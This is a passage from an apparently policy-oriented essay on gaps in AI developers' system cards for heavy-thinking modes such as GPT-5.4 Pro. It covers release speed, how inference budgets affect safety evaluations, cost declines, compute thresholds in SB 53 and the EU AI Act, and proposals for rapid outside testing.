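Secrecy is a good explanation for hidden traces and vague descriptions of the selector, but not for missing safety results. OpenAI could publish Pro's score on a biology test, or how often jailbreaks work on it, without revealing how Pro combines its attempts.

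It is also unclear whether companies need to keep the amount of compute secret. OpenAI already shows developers how many reasoning tokens they are billed for. xAI and Anthropic have disclosed how many agents or attempts they used. Meituan published its whole procedure, though it gives away its model weights and so has less to lose than a company that sells access to a closed model.

Some details, such as the prompts that drew dangerous answers from a model, could also help attackers. Under the pledges that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

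Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets, but they must still produce the report. They must also describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. For signatories of the EU code, secrecy is an even weaker reason to leave things out, because the AI Office receives the full text unless national security law forbids it. That text includes how the company got the model to perform at its best in each test.

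### Releases a few weeks apart

OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 between 5 March and 17 November 2026. That is about one every nine weeks, not counting the August update to GPT-5.6 or the later additions to GPT-6. Each release can come with several effort levels and a Pro mode, and a safety team that tested all of them would have little time before the next model arrived.

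Late reports lose value quickly when models are replaced this fast. GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025, and *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* identifies Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, as the first model that seemed to outclass it. If OpenAI had taken six weeks to publish a card, as xAI did with Grok 4, readers would have had it for only two weeks before Opus 4.6 came out. The EU code requires companies to update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but GPT-5.4 had two successors within about four months.

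Model documentation was already late before heavy-thinking modes became common. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard reasoning model, in late March 2025. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model still had no model card on 9 April. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major release more powerful than existing models.

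A Google spokesperson told the reporters on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and the documents were "forthcoming". If so, the delay came from writing or approving the card, not from testing. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

Outside experts blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that companies that couldn't keep their own basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

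The speed of releases can explain why a system card is a few weeks late, but not why GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't have one. OpenAI had a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking ready on launch day. Seven weeks later, it revised that card on the same day it added GPT-5.5 Pro's safeguards to the GPT-5.5 card, but it still left out GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Studies of models already replaced

Academic work on heavy-thinking modes is usually out of date when it appears. The GIM comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Pro came out in August 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The HEAVYSKILL experiments used GPT-5 Thinking, from August 2025. At OpenAI's current pace, a study that takes six months from first test to publication will appear almost three model families late.

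The delay comes partly from the other problems. Researchers need money for the queries, and they can't plan to study a mode if they learn about its existence or strength by chance. The accidental LAB-Bench result for GPT-5.2 Pro appeared only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro.

Outside testing can be faster than this. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, the month the model came out, because it already had the puzzles, software and a testing policy. Older studies also remain partly useful, since a finding about how votes fail, or about which questions benefit from more attempts, may hold for new models even when the scores don't.

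When a developer leaves its own product out of its card, outsiders seldom fill the gap while people are still using the product, because academic papers come out too late. None of this explains why the developer left the product out.

### What a rule could change

Legislators or regulators could remove the ambiguity about settings by requiring a report whenever a developer sells a mode that uses more test-time compute than its published safety tests allowed. The developer knows both figures before launch. A trigger based on capability, like Google's, is harder to apply because the developer can't tell whether testing is required without first testing the mode. A compute trigger would produce some unnecessary reports on harmless upgrades, but a short statement with a few test results could be enough for those.

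New York's new office could try this first. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its list covers "frontier model" and two kinds of developer, but not "substantially modified", which the law doesn't define.

A rule can also address late documentation by requiring companies to publish the report before they launch the model. Both state laws already do this for new models, and New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The $1 million maximum is about thirty times the cost of the 5,000-query test. But companies may respond by publishing less detailed reports. Critics had already complained in 2025 that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

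Enforcement is uncertain even for ordinary new models. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the week before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation, saying it was "confident in our compliance". Such disagreements will arise more easily over a new setting than over a new model with its own name.

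The cost of testing would remain, though a rule could make developers pay more of it, for example by requiring them to give outside evaluators free queries. Developers would still have a reason to hide good methods, because rivals would want to copy them. Regulators can ask to see the details in confidence, as the AI Office does, but that does little for subscribers or university researchers. Free queries and earlier access could save researchers a few months, but academic studies would still lag behind the market, because a paper that takes three months to write and review will be late for a model that lasts nine weeks.

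## What poor documentation costs users, researchers and risk assessors

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI upgraded GPT-6 Pro without changing its name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list three changes: faster responses, better use of plugins and tools, and several agents that can work on different parts of a task at once. Subscribers can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open finished tasks to see what each agent did. The entry gives no test scores, so subscribers can't tell from it whether Pro's answers improved, or on which kinds of question.

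The upgrade did reveal something about how Pro works, since OpenAI had said little more in its developer guide than that Pro mode does more model work. But Pro could be "faster" because the agents share the work, because OpenAI gave it better hardware, or because it now thinks less about each question. Less thinking could make it worse at the hard questions people buy it for.

In the GPT-6 Astra card, published six weeks before the upgrade, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not measured communication between agents working for the same user in Codex. The upgrade also made this gap in the safety evidence matter more, because Pro subscribers now have several agents working for them in ordinary chats.

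### Whether the dearer mode is worth its price

Suppose a subscriber pays $80 a month extra for a plan that includes Pro, and asks Pro 40 hard questions a month. If Pro gets ten percentage points more of them right, the subscriber gets four extra right answers at $20 each. The same-generation gaps reported earlier range from roughly 4 to 15 points, so an extra right answer could cost anywhere from $13 to $50. The subscriber knows the fee and can guess the number of questions, but has no figure for the gap.

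Users can't reliably measure the difference between the two modes by trying both for a few days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 385 questions in each mode. Putting the same questions to both modes lowers that number, though probably not below one or two hundred. The tester also has to know the right answers, and Pro has a weekly limit. Measuring the effect of an upgrade is harder still, because it requires results from the old version, and the October notes mention no way to go back to it.

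Other labels in ChatGPT's menu can change meaning too. OpenAI tells company customers that the model behind Instant can change as newer ones roll out. These customers may also see Pro Standard and Pro Extended in their menu, which OpenAI explains only as standard and extended reasoning effort. On 14 September, according to the release notes, OpenAI stopped Instant from switching automatically to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers. Subscribers who had never changed the menu setting may have started getting weaker answers to hard questions that day, even though the model they thought they were using was the same.

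### What most people have tried

In August 2025, a few days after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman reported that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before GPT-5, people had to pick a reasoning model from a menu, and Willison remarks on how few had done so.

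These are daily figures, but people have often read them as something else. Fast Company (2025) reported that just 1% of nonpaying users had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5's release, which sounds like the share who had ever tried one. Altman's figures don't reveal that share. If every Plus user opened ChatGPT daily and asked a reasoning model one question every two weeks, about 7% would use one on any given day, although all of them would have tried one. The daily figure would also be 7% if the same users came back every day and the other 93% never tried one. The figures do show that on a typical day most people's answers came from a model that hadn't reasoned first.

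The later figures also date from when GPT-5 was new and its router sent some questions to the reasoning model without users selecting it. OpenAI has since retired automatic switching for Plus and Pro, which could have lowered the share, but the share could also have risen as people got used to the menu.

OpenAI's newest report, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026), found that requests from businesses to large reasoning models have tripled in seven months. Because this figure counts requests, a few companies running agents all day could account for much of the growth. It also leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT at home. The same research found that people in technical fields use the strongest models more often. If so, programmers and scientists are judging AI by different systems than most other people are.

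Heavy-thinking modes reach a smaller group still. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. According to OpenAI's page on ChatGPT's models, the Free, Go and Plus plans don't include Pro, and the highest setting on Plus is High. Free and Go users who choose Think for a harder question get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family.

Fast Company argues that low use of reasoning models explains why the public was so unimpressed by GPT-5 after weeks of hype. This can only be part of the reason, because many of the complaints were about OpenAI removing older models that people had grown attached to. But the general point seems right. A person who watches a quick model fail at arithmetic may conclude that AI can't do arithmetic.

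Someone who reads that "ChatGPT" solved a research problem may also make the opposite mistake and trust the free version with a question it can't handle.

### Results that nobody can compare

If a paper says only that it tested GPT-5.4, readers can't tell which effort level or version was used, and scores can vary widely between them. In the GIM results described earlier, raising the model from low to extra high effort added 0.63 logits. On a problem with sharpness a = 1 where GPT-5.4 averaged 50% at low effort, that would raise its average to about 65%, and GPT-5.4 Pro at extra high effort would average about 74%. Two research groups could therefore correctly report scores for "GPT-5.4" that are 24 points apart.

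In studies that use the ChatGPT website, the model that answers can also change. Suppose one group asked Plus accounts 200 medical questions in early September, with the menu on Instant, and another group repeated the test in October. The first group may have had some answers from Thinking, while the second would have had none unless it selected Thinking. A group testing Pro on the $200 plan may reach the weekly limit partway through, after which ChatGPT switches to an older model at Medium. If the switch comes two-thirds of the way through the test, a true lead of 12 points over the older model will look like 8.

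McFadyen and colleagues' count of missing token budgets, mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to an audit of reporting. It covers only the limits used on particular benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often papers in general omit the effort level, but it suggests that omitting compute is normal.

Researchers could fix much of this in a sentence or two by reporting the date, the exact model, the effort level, whether Pro mode was on, the tools, and the tokens used. They can't report everything about a mode sold only by subscription, because the developer doesn't show them the number of attempts or the selector. In that case the date matters most, because a reader who sees "GPT-6 Pro, tested on 10 October 2026" at least knows that the result predates the upgrade.

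### A biology result with nothing to check it against

The accidental $6,000 run of LAB-Bench on GPT-5.2 Pro shows how a missing card affects a single result. The two researchers were preparing a safety evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and meant to compare it with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Pro's score of about 78% on Fig-QA, the part of the test about scientific figures, stood out.

A surprisingly high score can mean that a model is very good, that the test software has a bug, or that the model saw the questions in training. The usual first check is to compare the score with the developer's own. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that the researchers couldn't do this for LAB-Bench or any other safety-relevant test, because GPT-5.2 Pro had no card. Running the test again would have cost another $6,000 and repeated any bug.

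They had to infer GPT-5.4 Pro's abilities in biology from the general benchmarks in OpenAI's launch announcement. It scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 89.3% on web research, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on both. From these and similar results, they expected it to be the best model in the world on a virology test they hadn't run. That is a reasonable guess, but in the same set of scores GPT-5.4 Pro trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, by 42.7% to 44.4%. General benchmarks are weak evidence about virology when the strongest model differs from one benchmark to another.

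Their median guess is that GPT-5.2 Pro was the best available system for biology work with both helpful and harmful uses for at least two months, while most people working on AI safety paid it no attention. They add that better scores on such tests would have led them to expect dangerous capabilities sooner. Such forecasts influence what funders and governments prepare for, so a missing score can do some damage even if nobody misuses the model.

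### Which budget a safety test should use

A model can be below a danger threshold at one budget and above it at another. In the invented example used earlier, System A scored 60% at $100 per question and 70% at $1,000. If a company's policy required extra safeguards at 65%, whether System A needed them would depend on which budget the testers picked.

Risk assessors can reasonably test a model at its everyday setting, which shows what most customers will get, or at the highest setting on sale, which shows what any customer could get. For severe risks, it makes more sense to base the test on how much someone who might do the harm could spend per task, which depends on how many tasks the harm requires. A criminal group that needs one good answer can afford $1,000 for it, but a fraud that needs 10,000 good answers would cost $10 million at the same rate. A test for the first kind of harm should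 therefore use a far larger budget per task than a test for the second.

Ord (2025) also argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, that a thief gains little from running a stolen model as a business if it needs a lot of inference compute to perform well, because the running costs remain. But a thief who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon has only a few questions and can use a lot of compute on each, which makes more models good enough for that purpose.

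An earlier post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, was more optimistic. In January 2025, when o3-preview cost about $3,000 per puzzle at its heaviest setting, it argued that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output at that price. But it also estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate the $3,000 puzzle would cost about $40 now, so high prices gave some protection, but only for a short time.

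### Testing at several budgets

Brown wants developers to publish capability curves and revise their preparedness frameworks to allow for "realistic high-compute use". With a curve, a developer can test at budgets it can afford and extrapolate to larger ones. It could then state the threshold result as a budget, for example that the model probably reaches the danger level at around $5,000 per task.

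Projections like this have wide margins. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 tasks with 1 million tokens each and 30 of 100 with 10 million. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line through those points gains ten points per tenfold increase and reaches 50% at a billion tokens. The projected score is

projection = y₂ + 2 × (y₂ − y₁)

where y₁ and y₂ are the two measured scores. Any error in y₂ counts three times and any error in y₁ twice. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% margin is about 31 points either way, so the true score could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. More tasks and more budgets would narrow this, at a price.

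The line may also not be straight. Ord notes that current methods often hit plateaus that extra compute can't overcome. In a comment on the January 2025 post, the writer Gwern compares search at inference time to a stimulant whose effect on the score is immediate but then levels off, after which only a smarter model helps. A straight-line projection would then exaggerate the danger. It can also underestimate the danger when a model needs a minimum amount of compute to succeed. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who tested completion at 1, 5 and 20 million would have recorded zero each time and projected zero for larger budgets too.

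AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it finds by raising a model's token budget until more tokens no longer help it complete harder tasks. A model that fails below that level may only have run out of tokens, so failures above it are better evidence of what the model can't do. AISI also reports how reliably a model succeeds at each budget, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from a budget that was too small.

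This is a better basis for a safety decision than a fixed limit, but an evaluator can tell that a model has stopped improving only after paying for runs beyond that point. Evaluators also need to recheck the budget for each generation, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks, the latest models were still improving beyond 100 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion. A billion tokens would cost $20,000 at Gemini 4 Carbon's output price of $20 per million, although much of that would be input the agent reads, which is usually cheaper.

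AISI lists how to project high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open question. Until someone answers it, projections are most useful for deciding which high-budget runs to pay for. If the projected range includes the danger threshold, the developer should pay for the run.

### How soon an expensive result becomes cheap

Epoch AI's price estimates suggest that high cost is only briefly a reason for a developer to dismiss a dangerous result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full study, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same rate as about 47% per quarter since 2023. At that rate, a result that few people would pay $10,000 to produce today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

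Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues, who found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME. It also cites Cottier and colleagues, whose estimates for token prices run from tenfold to a thousandfold, depending on the level of performance. The time until a cost C falls to a lower cost c, if costs fall r-fold a year, is

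years = log(C / c) / log(r)

| Yearly fall | $10,000 after one year | After two years | Time to reach $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $3,100 | $960 | 3.9 years |
| 13-fold | $770 | $59 | 1.8 years |
| 24.5-fold | $410 | $17 | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a result that only a well-funded group can afford today would be affordable to an ordinary person in about four years.

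Epoch measured how fast costs fell on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. A computer can check the answers on these benchmarks, and nobody knows whether the cost of help with a laboratory procedure falls as fast. Epoch's figure also describes the cheapest way to reach a given score, which is usually a newer model. In Roodman and Bye's example, o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 for 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for a few hundredths of a cent. The price of the computing itself has fallen much more slowly.

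Next year, a new model will probably do for $770 what today's model does in a $10,000 run. The same run on today's model will still cost more than $770, and the new model should get its own safety tests. The expensive run is useful as a warning because developers and governments can use it to estimate what ordinary models will be able to do in a year or two, while there is still time to build safeguards. That warning is lost if the developer never does the run or doesn't publish it.

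### What happens to training-compute thresholds

Laws such as SB 53 and the EU's AI Act use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny, with thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations respectively. Ord argues that inference scaling weakens this approach. A model trained with 10^24 operations, below both thresholds, might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10^27.

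The example relies on an Epoch AI study's estimate that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times more training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute is four tenfold steps, so it is equivalent to multiplying training compute by between 81 (3^4) and 10,000 (10^4). The model would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 operations. Ord's figure is in that range. At the low end, however, the model would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. The estimate also dates from 2023, before reasoning models, and Ord says the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

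Using 10,000 times more compute is affordable for a single question. The quick reply priced earlier cost $0.006, so 10,000 times as much would be $60. Ord expects the problem to appear first when someone uses a very large multiple of the usual compute on a handful of important tasks.

Ord wants to keep the thresholds because models with the most training compute also gain from extra inference, so they are still likely to be the most capable. One fix would be to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use a lot of inference. Ord worries that this would make the rule less clear, when clarity is its main virtue. It would also cover far more models than it might seem to, because nearly every serious developer now trains its models to reason at length.

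The other fix is to regulate by measured capability and have evaluators assume a large inference budget. According to Ord, California's law doesn't allow this, but the EU's does, because the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on what it can do. Regulators would then have to choose an inference budget, as everyone else does.

Heavy thinking inside a company is harder for outsiders to see than any product. A developer can run a model at great expense to produce training data, train a new model on the results, and repeat. Ord notes that EU obligations apply only once a company puts the model on the market, so a company's best system could improve a great deal before outsiders knew. He therefore suggests requiring companies to report what their systems can already do and how they expect to improve them soon, which a system card for each product wouldn't cover.

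### Rapid outside testing

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test every major release that lacks a substantial card. They would prepare the software, run it as soon as a model came out, and publish the results. The paper suggests starting with two biology tests, a test of attacks on blockchain programs, and Petri, which tests for misaligned behaviour.

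If each test cost $6,000, as the LAB-Bench accident did, running four tests would cost $24,000 per release. OpenAI has been releasing a new family about every nine weeks, so covering its Pro modes would cost around $140,000 a year plus salaries. That is a large expense for a university group but a small one for a large foundation. Waiting a year would cut the cost of a $6,000 result to about $460, at the rate of price decline Epoch estimates, but by then most users will have moved on to another model.

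Outsiders would still miss some things. They can't test before release, and they have to test by hand if a mode has no API. If a developer's filters block questions about dangerous biology, outsiders can only measure the product with its safeguards on. That is the right way to judge what a customer can do today, but it may badly understate the model's capabilities, and so what someone could get from it by stealing or jailbreaking it. Only the developer, or a body with special access such as AISI, can test the model without the filters.

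One commenter on the proposal raised a different objection, that safety tests also measure capability and so might amount to free work for the military. That could be a reason to keep some details private, but it is a weak reason not to run the tests, since a defence ministry can pay for its own.

Developers could make the easiest fixes themselves. OpenAI already keeps a dated log of changes to the Astra card. If it had added a line for the October upgrade, with a few scores from before and after, subscribers could have seen whether their mode had improved, and researchers would have known which results were out of date. The post also calls for safety teams to agree on a standard set of benchmarks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to publish the results so that readers can compare models directly.

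### How much harm has come of it

The people who complained about GPT-5.4 Pro also think it "highly unlikely" that the model poses a catastrophic risk. Their main reason is that OpenAI applies its safeguards, such as the classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons, to every closed model it sells, including Pro.

This argument is persuasive for misuse of OpenAI's models so far. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the strict safeguards were in place whether or not Pro was more capable. The argument is weaker when a standard model falls just below a threshold, because the developer may choose lighter safeguards based on that model's score, and the heavy version then gets the same ones.

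Classifiers also don't help a subscriber who trusts an overconfident answer, or a researcher who spends $6,000 on a result and can't check it. Each of these losses is small and most go unnoticed, so they are hard to weigh against the cost of better documentation.

The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models. Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking and run eight attempts or 800, without any filters a company would have added. Developers can't withdraw the weights if the heavy version later turns out to be dangerous, so they have to test it at large compute budgets before release.
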